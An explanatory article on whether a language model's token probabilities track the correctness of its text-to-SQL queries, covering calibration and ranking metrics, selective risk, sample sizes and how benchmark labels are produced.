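# Do a language model's token probabilities show whether its SQL queries are correct?

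## Generated SQL, token probabilities and confidence

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most relational databases accept. A relational database keeps its data in tables with named columns, and its schema lists those tables and columns and the links between them. Text-to-SQL systems exist mainly for the many people who need figures from a database but cannot write SQL. Most recent systems use a large language model, which writes text in small pieces and computes a probability for each piece as it goes.

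If correct queries regularly received higher token probabilities than wrong ones, a system could use those probabilities as a measure of confidence and flag doubtful answers before anyone acted on them. The model already computes the probabilities, so getting them takes almost no extra computation, but not every company provides them to customers. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, could not get them for Anthropic's Claude.

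### From a question to rows

One small example runs through this section. It comes from a database about books, which Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, used in a study of how people work with a text-to-SQL tool. The question is "How many authors are named Adam?" The part of the schema that matters is a table, `author`, with a column `author_name`. A text-to-SQL system puts the question and the schema into the model's prompt, and the model should write something like this:

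```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE 'Adam%'
```

The `FROM` clause picks the table. The `WHERE` clause keeps the rows whose name begins with "Adam", since the percent sign stands for any run of characters. `COUNT(*)` counts the remaining rows. The query returns one row with one number, 21.

Now add a single character:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
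```

This query accepts "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counts Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. The database returns 39 with no error or warning, and 39 is as believable a count as 21. Four of the ten people who used the tool in the study submitted a query like this.

### What a token probability measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it uses the prompt and the tokens written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the query is complete. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token that was picked.

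Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the exact string. For a question q, a schema S and a query Q made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ:

Pr(Q | q, S) = p(y₁ | q, S) × p(y₂ | q, S, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | q, S, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the system's output as the query with the highest Pr(Q | q, S). It separately requires that a correct query return what the question asks for when it is run. Having the highest probability doesn't guarantee that a query meets this requirement, because the probability measures how expected the text is after a given prompt, not what a database returns when it executes that text.

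The Adam query shows how a model can give a high probability to a token that makes the query wrong. Suppose that after writing `LIKE '` the model gives 0.7 to a percent sign and 0.25 to `Adam` (the numbers are invented). Wrapping a search word in two percent signs is common in SQL, so a model that learned from such text would probably favor the percent sign. But the 0.7 does not reflect how many people called Adams are in the table, because the model has not run the query. At most it has seen a few rows. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) includes three sample rows from each table in its prompts, and these would seldom include an Adams.

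The later tokens do not correct the mistake. Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so `Adam`, the second percent sign and the closing quotation mark are all almost certain once the first percent sign is in place. A wrong query can therefore consist almost entirely of tokens with probabilities near 1.

A correct query can also have a low probability, because the same meaning can be written in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that probability is split between "computer" and "PC" even where both are valid answers, so the probability of either word understates that of their shared meaning. SQL has many such equivalents. Entezari Maleki and colleagues list upper-case and lower-case keywords, the two ways of writing "not equal" (`!=` and `<>`), and conditions that mean the same in either order.

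There is still good reason to expect token probabilities to be related to correctness. A model trained on much correct SQL should tend to assign higher probability to correct SQL than to incorrect SQL, and it should spread probability less widely when a question has one obvious reading than when the question is vague. The strength of the relationship has to be measured.

### Three outcomes, one of them silent

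A generated query can end in one of three ways.

| Query for "How many authors are named Adam?" | What comes back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM authors WHERE author_name LIKE 'Adam%'` | An error, because the table is `author`, not `authors` | Fails to run |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'` | 39 | Runs and returns wrong rows |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM author WHERE author_name LIKE 'Adam%'` | 21 | Returns the right rows |

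A database engine can detect what makes a query fail to run, such as a misspelled column or a keyword from the wrong dialect of SQL. A query that runs returns the wrong rows when it doesn't match the question. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a query that ends in `LIMIT 1`, and so returns a single row, although the user wanted ties included. In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model selected the column `shipment_id` where the question called for `invoice_number`. Both columns exist, so the database does not report an error.

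When a query fails to run, software can usually fix it automatically, because the model can use the error message to try again. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about Chicago crime records that checked each query and retried when the check failed. The loop repaired all 160 queries that failed at the first attempt. Four to six questions in every run still got wrong results, mostly because the model interpreted an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. The loop could not correct these queries because they passed the check.

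Queries that return the wrong rows can also be far more common than queries that fail to run. In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), which uses Oracle databases, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 95 queries. Of these, 75 matched the result of the human-written reference query, 19 ran but returned a different result, and one failed to run. But in *BIRD-Persona* (2026), 16.4% of the queries written by Google's small Gemma-4-26B model still failed to run, mostly because of syntax errors and columns that do not exist.

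Successful execution is weak evidence of a correct answer. Richardson tested this on 800 questions by checking whether each query ran and returned rows. This check separated correct from wrong queries no better than chance, because wrong queries ran and returned rows about as often as correct ones.

For a user who cannot read SQL, a query that returns a wrong answer is more dangerous than one that fails with an error message, because the wrong answer looks the same as a right one. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) imagines a regional sales manager who asks which store in her city sold the most of a product last week. She receives the name of a store but cannot check whether the query used the right table or the right definition of a week. Wu argues that a system which is right 85% of the time, but cannot indicate which 85%, has removed the analyst without removing the uncertainty. A software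 agent that acts on the answer has the same problem.

Being able to read SQL does not reliably stop people from submitting wrong answers. All twenty participants in the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng knew SQL, and the ten who used the tool could see and edit every query. They still submitted 65 wrong answers out of 120. Of these, 34 came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible result, 11 produced errors, 5 came back empty and 4 could not be classified. The other 11 were non-answers, all from one participant whose system kept timing out. Users' remarks of satisfaction while working did not reliably predict a correct answer either, although only four users of the tool left recordings clear enough to analyse. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people step-by-step explanations, diagrams of the query or a clarifying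 dialogue, and found that these aids had limited effects on the speed and accuracy with which people found and repaired errors.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

A confidence score is a single number for a whole query, meant to be higher when the query is more likely to be correct. Computing one from token probabilities requires a pooling rule, which is a formula that combines them, such as their product or mean. The score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of queries with that score that are correct. For example, 80% of the queries scored 0.8 should be correct.

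Over-confidence means that the scores are higher than the share of queries that are correct. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.9 to each of 200 queries, including the `'%Adam%'` query, and only 120 of them return the right rows. The system is over-confident because only 60% of the queries are correct, not 90%. Over-confidence has to be judged across a group of queries, and the Adam query alone would not show it, since even with perfect calibration one in ten queries scored at 0.9 is wrong on average.

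A model can also be under-confident, because SQL allows the same query to be written in several ways. Say the model gives a probability of 0.45 to the correct Adam query with `COUNT(*)`, 0.35 to the same query with `COUNT(author_id)`, and 0.15 to a version in lower case. All three return 21. The system outputs the first with a score of 0.45, although the correct queries have a total probability of 0.95. If this happens on many questions, queries with a score of 0.45 will be correct far more often than 45% of the time. Length also lowers the score when it is the product of the token probabilities. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of about 0.45, and Entezari Maleki and colleagues warn that long queries can get disproportionately low scores for this reason.

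A trustworthy score is most useful to people building systems that must decide, for each question, whether to run the query, decline to answer or ask a person. Asking takes someone's time and does not always change the answer. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants total revenue when it is unclear whether a pending order counts. The two readings give different totals if that order is worth $50, but both give $100 if it is worth nothing.

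### Spider and BIRD

Most of the evidence on confidence in text-to-SQL comes from two public benchmarks. Each contains questions, databases and reference queries, which people wrote to serve as the correct answers. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing questions and queries for 200 databases. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD as a harder test with larger and messier data.

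| | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 |
| Subject areas | 138 | 37 |
| Tables per database, on average | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Rows per database, on average | about 2,000 | about 549,000 |
| Needs knowledge from outside the database | No | Yes |

Spider mainly tests whether a model can generalise to new schemas, since the databases in its test set do not appear in its training set. Its queries fall into four levels of difficulty. An easy question asks for the number of cars with more than four cylinders, which takes one table and one condition. An extra hard one asks for the average life expectancy in countries where English is not the official language, which takes a query inside a query. The dataset is otherwise tidy, because Yu and colleagues left out vague questions and questions that need outside knowledge, and replaced abbreviated column names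 such as `stu_id` with ordinary words.

BIRD restores much of that difficulty. Many of its databases come from public collections of real data, and their values can be awkward to use. For example, one column stores salaries as text with a currency sign and commas, so a query has to strip those characters before it can compute an average. Many questions also depend on facts that the schema does not show. BIRD supplies these in a sentence of "evidence", such as that "center" corresponds to `pos = C` in a basketball database. With the evidence, GPT-4's accuracy on the test questions rose from 34.88% to 54.89%, and people's accuracy rose from 72.37% to 92.96%. Two studies on BIRD are therefore hard to compare if only one of them put the evidence into the prompt. Both benchmarks also contain some faulty reference queries, a problem that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues,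 2026) examined for a variant of Spider.

Scores on Spider and BIRD depend heavily on the model and the year. The best system in the original Spider paper reached 12.4% on a strict measure that compared the parts of the query rather than the rows it returned. The top score on Spider's leaderboard, measured by returned rows, rose from 53.5% to 85.3% in the three years before BIRD appeared, and Dave and colleagues cite 91.2% for a later system. They give 81.67% as the strongest published test result on BIRD, and The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80.04% for Google's model.

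Studies of confidence often use much weaker models than these. Richardson's main experiment scored queries written by GPT-4o-mini, which was right on only 45.1% of its BIRD questions. A model that is right 80% of the time makes fewer errors, but they may be harder to spot. When Richardson switched to a somewhat stronger model to write the queries, a checking model was worse at telling correct queries from wrong ones.

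## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

A confidence score can track correctness in two ways. It can rank queries well, so that correct ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also be calibrated, so that the score matches the chance that the query is correct. A score can have either property without the other, so the two need to be measured separately.

Every measure in this section needs a score for each query and a label marking it correct or wrong. Developers rarely publish such measurements for their models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's scores for SQL therefore has to take the measurements themselves.

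Ten invented queries are enough to show how the measures work:

| Score | Queries | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Five of the ten queries are correct. Queries with high scores are correct more often than those with low scores, so the score gives some information about correctness. But 0.9 is much too high for a group that is 60% correct, and 0.2 is too low for a group that is 40% correct.

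### Ranking: AUROC

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the chance that a random correct query scores higher than a random wrong one. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct query scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong query. The correct query scores higher in 3 × 3 = 9 pairs and lower in 2 × 2 = 4, and the other 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60, a little better than guessing.

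AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for scores that can't be read as probabilities. For example, the mean logarithm of a query's token probabilities is not itself a probability, but a query that scores −0.05 can still be ranked above one that scores −0.20. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the signals it compares have different scales.

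A strictly increasing transformation therefore cannot improve the ranking. Halving every score, squaring it or taking its logarithm leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled queries, is normally such a transformation, and Liu and colleagues found exactly the same AUROC before and after applying it. A better ranking requires a different score or additional information.

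### Calibration: the reliability diagram, ECE and the signed gap

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

Pr(query is correct | score = p) = p

Two queries rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers usually sort queries into bins of similar scores and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of its queries that are correct.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the mean score of each bin on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it over-confidence, and points above it under-confidence. The ten queries give one point below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.6), and one above it, at (0.2, 0.4). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the basic diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point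 based on five queries looks as important as one based on 500. Liu and colleagues show this by drawing larger markers for fuller bins. In one of their diagrams, a single marker represents 67.4% of the queries.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the mean score and the share correct, weighted by the number of queries in each bin:

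ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of queries in bin b and N is the total. The example gives ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.25, so the scores are off by 25 percentage points on average.

The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so ECE cannot distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence. The signed gap can:

signed gap = mean score − share of all queries that are correct

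A positive gap means that the scores are too high on average. In the example, the mean score is 0.55 and the share correct is 0.50, so the gap is +0.05. It is this small only because over-confidence in the high scores almost cancels under-confidence in the low ones. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when the errors in all bins have the same sign. A large ECE with a small signed gap therefore means that some scores are too high and others too low, so adding or subtracting a constant will not fix them.

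It makes sense to report both ECE and the signed gap. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports both for a model trained on different amounts of data. As the amount grew, the model's ECE went up and down between 4.1% and 9.6%. The signed gap was +4.8 points with the least data and +6.6 with the most, which showed that the model was over-confident.

### The Brier score

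The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct query and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the three correct queries at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.2, the two correct queries contribute 0.64 each and the three wrong ones 0.04 each. The total for the ten queries is 3.05, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.305. More than half of the total comes from the two wrong queries that scored 0.9.

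The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct query and 0 for an incorrect one. It needs no bins, and the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being correct. Suppose a query has a 60% chance of being correct. A confidence of 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, while a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible.

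The Brier score combines calibration and ranking. In the example, 0.065 of the 0.305 is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the share of queries that are correct (½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.2²). Better calibration would remove this part. The other 0.24 would remain because the confidence score does not separate correct from wrong queries well enough.

A Brier score also depends on how often the model is right. If a fraction p of the queries is correct and every query gets the calibrated score p, the Brier score is p × (1 − p), called the base rate. Liu and colleagues give base rates of 0.2300 for a small Llama model on BIRD and 0.2489 for a larger one, and warn against comparing Brier scores between models with such different accuracies. If both models gave constant scores like this, the smaller one would appear better by 0.019, even though neither model's scores would distinguish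 correct queries from incorrect ones.

The effect can be much larger. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) scored queries from two models on two benchmarks, with accuracy ranging from 19.6% to 77.6%. The base rates for the four sets of queries range from 0.16 to 0.25. The lowest is for the set with 19.6% accuracy, because predicting failure every time would be right about 80% of the time. Reports of a Brier score should therefore include its base rate.

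### A good result on one measure can hide a useless score

The next table keeps the same ten queries and changes only their scores.

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.305 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 for every query | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 becomes 0.6, and 0.2 becomes 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 for every correct query, 0.15 for every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.30 |

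Giving every query a score of 0.5 can make calibration perfect and even lower the Brier score, but it doesn't help anyone decide which queries to check. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score to guard against this. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the problem is easiest to miss when a model is very accurate. If a model is right on 95% of its queries and gives all of them a score of 0.97, its ECE is an excellent 0.02, but the scores don't distinguish the wrong queries from the correct ones.

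Changing the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them perfectly calibrated and leaves AUROC at 0.60. The Brier score falls to 0.24, only 0.01 below that of the constant score, which is the largest improvement possible with such a weak ranking.

The score in the last row ranks the queries perfectly, so a system that ran every query scoring above 0.2 would make no mistakes. But this score has a worse ECE and Brier score than the constant score, so a researcher who chose between them by either metric alone would reject the better one.

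Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, because it doesn't measure whether scores match the actual probability of being correct. But Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a system deciding when to abstain only needs a good ranking. Which property matters more depends on how the score is used. A person who sees "90%" next to an answer, or an agent that weighs the harm of an error against the burden of asking, needs a calibrated number. A team that sets a cutoff from its own labelled queries needs only good ranking. Ranking still has to come first when choosing a score, because rescaling with labelled queries can correct poor calibration but not poor ranking.

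### How the bins change ECE

ECE depends on how the queries are grouped into bins. In the original example, ECE is 0.25 with one bin for each score. If all ten queries go into a single bin, it falls to |0.50 − 0.55| = 0.05, because errors in opposite directions cancel when bins are too wide. With a separate bin for every query, it rises to 0.43, because each score is compared with an outcome of 0 or 1. When bins have too few queries, chance variation is counted as miscalibration. Even the perfectly calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would have an ECE of 0.48 with one query per bin.

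There are two common ways to draw the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, for example into ten bins from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. Equal-size bins each hold the same number of queries, and Liu and colleagues call ECE computed with these bins adaptive calibration error (ACE). The choice matters most when the scores are bunched together. This can happen with token probabilities because most tokens in a query have probabilities close to 1, so their mean is too. If every query scores between 0.92 and 0.99, ten equal-width bins put all of them in one bin, and ECE equals the absolute value of the signed gap. Ten equal-size bins would still separate the queries near 0.92 from those near 0.99.

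Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how much the choice of bins can change expected calibration error (ECE). They asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used a few round numbers most of the time. For one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, the same answers and confidence scores gave an ECE of 0.115 with ten equal-width bins and 0.078 with ten equal-size bins. Increasing the number of equal-width bins raised ECE to 0.132 with 15 bins and 0.145 with 20. If a method's ECE is 0.03 lower but was computed with different bins, the drop may not mean that the method improved calibration.

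Equal-size bins are usually better than equal-width bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration error they knew, with scores distributed like those of real image classifiers. Equal-size bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error. The best number of bins grew with the number of examples. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) later derived an optimal number in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest using as many equal-size bins as possible while the share of correct predictions still rises from each bin to the next.

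The choice of measure can change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues used different versions of ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Their choice using the standard version, with equal-width bins, matched the choice based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven using their own version.

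### How many labelled queries are enough

ECE is biased upwards in small samples, and the bias is worst for well-calibrated scores. If each query in a bin of 50 has an 80% chance of being correct, the bin will seldom contain exactly 40 correct queries. The observed share will typically differ from 80% by about 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 4.5 percentage points. ECE averages the absolute differences across bins, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel. Five hundred queries in ten such bins would therefore give an ECE of about 0.045 even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

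AUROC has sampling error too, but it does not drift in one direction in the same way. The researchers Hanley and McNeil published a formula for its standard error (SE), where A is the AUROC and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong queries:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Medical researchers use the formula to plan studies. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with lung failure, calculated that 193 patients and an expected AUROC of 0.75 would give an interval from 0.66 to 0.84.

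The table below shows both calculations for text-to-SQL, assuming that half the queries are correct, the AUROC is 0.70, and ECE uses ten equal-size bins, each with between 20% and 80% of its queries correct.

| Labelled queries | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 | Typical ECE of a perfectly calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.04 |
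| 1,534 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.01 |

The row with 800 queries matches the size of Richardson's main experiment, and 1,534 is the size of the BIRD development set, which many studies use for testing. At these sizes, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.03. An ECE that low is good evidence that a score has no large calibration error, but a method with an ECE of 0.03 is not clearly better than one with 0.04.

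Detecting small calibration errors takes far more data. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. They averaged squared gaps rather than absolute ones, so these thresholds apply only roughly to ordinary ECE. A team can run a similar check on its own data by keeping the scores, repeatedly drawing random outcomes as if each score were the true probability of a correct query, and computing ECE each time. If the real ECE is well within the range of the simulated ones, the data do not show miscalibration.

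Results from medical statistics also suggest that measuring how well scores rank cases takes less data than measuring their calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a model that diagnoses blood clots. With 461 patients, about 100 of whom had a clot, the confidence interval for AUROC was 0.09 wide on average. The interval for the calibration slope, which is 1 when scores are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was 0.46 wide, and doubling the number of patients only narrowed it to 0.33.

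When a model is very accurate, even a large test set can contain too few wrong queries. If 90% of 800 queries are correct, only 80 are wrong, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of at least ±0.05 for an AUROC of 0.70, compared with about ±0.04 if half the queries were wrong. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases of the event that a medical score predicts, and preferably 200 or more. For SQL, this would mean at least 100 wrong queries, or about 1,000 queries in total for a model that is right 90% of the time.

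Comparing two scores is easier than measuring either one precisely, provided both are tested on the same queries. A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

1. Draw 800 queries at random from the 800 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the AUROC of both scores on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 2,000 as Richardson did.
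4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

An unusually easy sample tends to raise both AUROCs, so much of the increase cancels in the difference. How much cancels depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) lists this correlation among the factors for planning such comparisons. For two uncorrelated scores with AUROCs near 0.70, the interval for the difference on 800 queries would be about 0.10 wide, while Richardson's paired intervals were between 0.04 and 0.09 wide. Even so, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two AUROCs is usually too small to establish on a test set of this size.

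These intervals also assume that the queries are independent. Queries on the same database often share a confusing column or an unusual date format, and Richardson's 800 queries came from only eight databases. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how the scores would compare on another database.

### Coverage and selective risk

The measures so far describe the score. Someone who runs a text-to-SQL system also needs to know what happens when the system answers only the questions whose queries score at or above a threshold t. Two numbers describe this:

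coverage = queries with a score of at least t / all queries

selective risk = wrong queries with a score of at least t / queries with a score of at least t

With a threshold of 0.5, the system in the example answers five of its ten questions and gets two of those five wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 40%. With no threshold, it answers all ten and the risk is 50%. Refusing half the questions lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, which few users would consider worthwhile.

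Changing the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 does not affect these results, because the order stays the same. It would affect a system with a fixed threshold of 0.8, which would stop answering. Calibration also matters to anyone who sets the threshold by reading the scores as probabilities. With the original scores, they would expect one in ten of the answers scored 0.9 to be wrong, but four in ten would be.

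A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. With a useful score, the curve starts low, where the system answers only when it is most confident, and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage. With a constant score, the system can only answer everything or nothing, and choosing questions at random gives a flat line. Unlike AUROC, the curve reflects the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time but has a poor AUROC can still have lower selective risk at every useful coverage than a model that is right 45% of the time and has a good AUROC.

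The area under this curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the mean selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to errors with the highest scores. Suppose ten queries are ranked from highest score to lowest, and one is wrong. If the wrong query ranks first, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10, which average 0.29. If it ranks second, the mean is 0.19, and if it ranks last, 0.01. Moving the error down one place lowers the area by 0.10 at the top of the ranking and by 0.01 at the bottom.

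Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. Each place in the ranking then counts the same, 0.01 in this example, and the area is the average risk that a question leads to an undetected error. Switching to this measure changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of their six datasets. A heavy penalty for confident errors may still suit text-to-SQL, where a wrong answer with a high score is the least likely to be checked. But the formula for the standard area fixes the size of that penalty without any estimate of the harm such an error does.

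Summary areas are mainly useful for comparing methods. A team deploying a system learns more from the coverage at a risk it can accept, such as the share of questions answered when at most 5% of the answers may be wrong. It should choose the threshold on one set of labelled queries and measure coverage and risk on another, as Richardson did by splitting the questions in half. If it uses the same queries for both, the threshold will partly fit chance features of those queries, and the risk will look lower than it is.

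Even a fresh test only estimates the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered queries. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound to turn that estimate into an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability, as long as future questions resemble the tested ones. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 answered queries without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 5%. With one error, 93 are needed. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best requires a stricter bound, because each additional threshold is another chance to get a low error rate by luck.

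## Deciding which queries count as correct

Judging thousands of queries by hand would take too long, so researchers usually label each generated query by comparing it with the benchmark's reference query. The label is correct only if the comparison is sound and the reference query answers the question.

| Type of label | A query counts as correct if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | it is written like the reference query | Rejects correct queries written another way |
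| Execution match | it returns the same result as the reference query on the benchmark's own database | Accepts wrong queries that match by accident |
| Test suite | it returns the same result on many databases with the same schema | Can reject a query over data that would never occur |
| Formal equivalence check | a solver finds no small database on which the results differ | Does not support all of SQL |
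| Expert judgement | a person finds that it answers the question | Slow, and experts sometimes disagree |

Only the last one can catch a mistake in the reference query.

### Comparing the text of two queries

Exact text match rejects many correct queries. For example, a query can find the latest date in a table by using `MAX` or by sorting the dates in descending order and keeping the first row. Spider's original metric was more lenient because it split both queries into clauses and ignored their order. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) tested a version of this metric on queries from 21 systems. The metric wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It also ignored the values in conditions, so a query that filtered for the wrong name could pass.

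These errors matter for studies of confidence because a model can rightly be confident in a query that is written differently from the reference. Jiamiao Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme in which one text-to-SQL model's scores looked much better calibrated when the labels came from a test suite rather than from exact match.

### Accidental matches on one database

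Execution match compares what two queries return, so it accepts different ways of writing the same query. The details of the comparison vary. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that BIRD compares results as sets of rows. This ignores row order and repeated rows, so a query that returns the right rows in the wrong order still passes.

The larger problem is that two different queries can return the same result on one database by accident. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, found an example in BIRD. The question asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The two queries differ in what they count:

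```sql
SELECT COUNT(city) ...
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT city) ...
```

The first query counts rows and the second counts distinct cities. Every city in Orange County has only one row, so both return the same number. In Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 cities, the first query would return more than twice the right number. This faulty query is BIRD's own reference query. A query that returned the right number as a constant, without reading the table, would also pass.

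Zhong and colleagues studied 21 systems and found that, on average, 6.5% of queries matched on Spider's own database but failed on other databases. The share rose from 3.6% for easy questions to 11.0% for the hardest ones. Wrong labels of this kind are therefore most common on the hardest questions, where a confidence score would be most useful.

### Test suites and the search for a counterexample

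A test suite reduces accidental matches by running both queries on many databases with the same schema. Zhong and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing `age >= 34` with `age > 34` or dropping a condition. This gave 94 changed queries per reference query on average.
2. They filled 1,000 databases per schema with random data. They mixed in values from the reference query and close variants, so that some people would be exactly 34.
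3. They kept a database only if it separated the reference query from a changed query that the databases kept so far had missed.

The resulting suite had about 42 databases per question. The full set of random databases distinguished more than 99% of the changed queries from the reference, compared with 95% for Spider's own database. Running all the reference queries on the suite took 75 minutes on one processor instead of about one minute.

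A query that is equivalent to the reference always passes the suite. But random data can break rules that hold in the real world. In a table of basketball games, `A_wins` and `scoreA > scoreB` should mean the same thing, yet a random database may contain a team that won with fewer points. The suite would then reject a query that is correct on any real data.

Zhong and colleagues published test suites for Spider and ten other datasets, but not for BIRD, which appeared later. Researchers have since tried two other ways of finding data that separates a generated query from its reference. One, by Klopfenstein and colleagues, uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They translate both queries into such conditions, and the solver looks for a database with at most five rows per table on which the results differ. This usually takes only seconds, but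 if the solver finds nothing, the queries may still differ on larger databases. It could handle 94% to 97% of the query pairs they tested from BIRD, but only 51% to 61% of those from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider. When they applied it to ten systems, measured accuracy on BIRD fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points.

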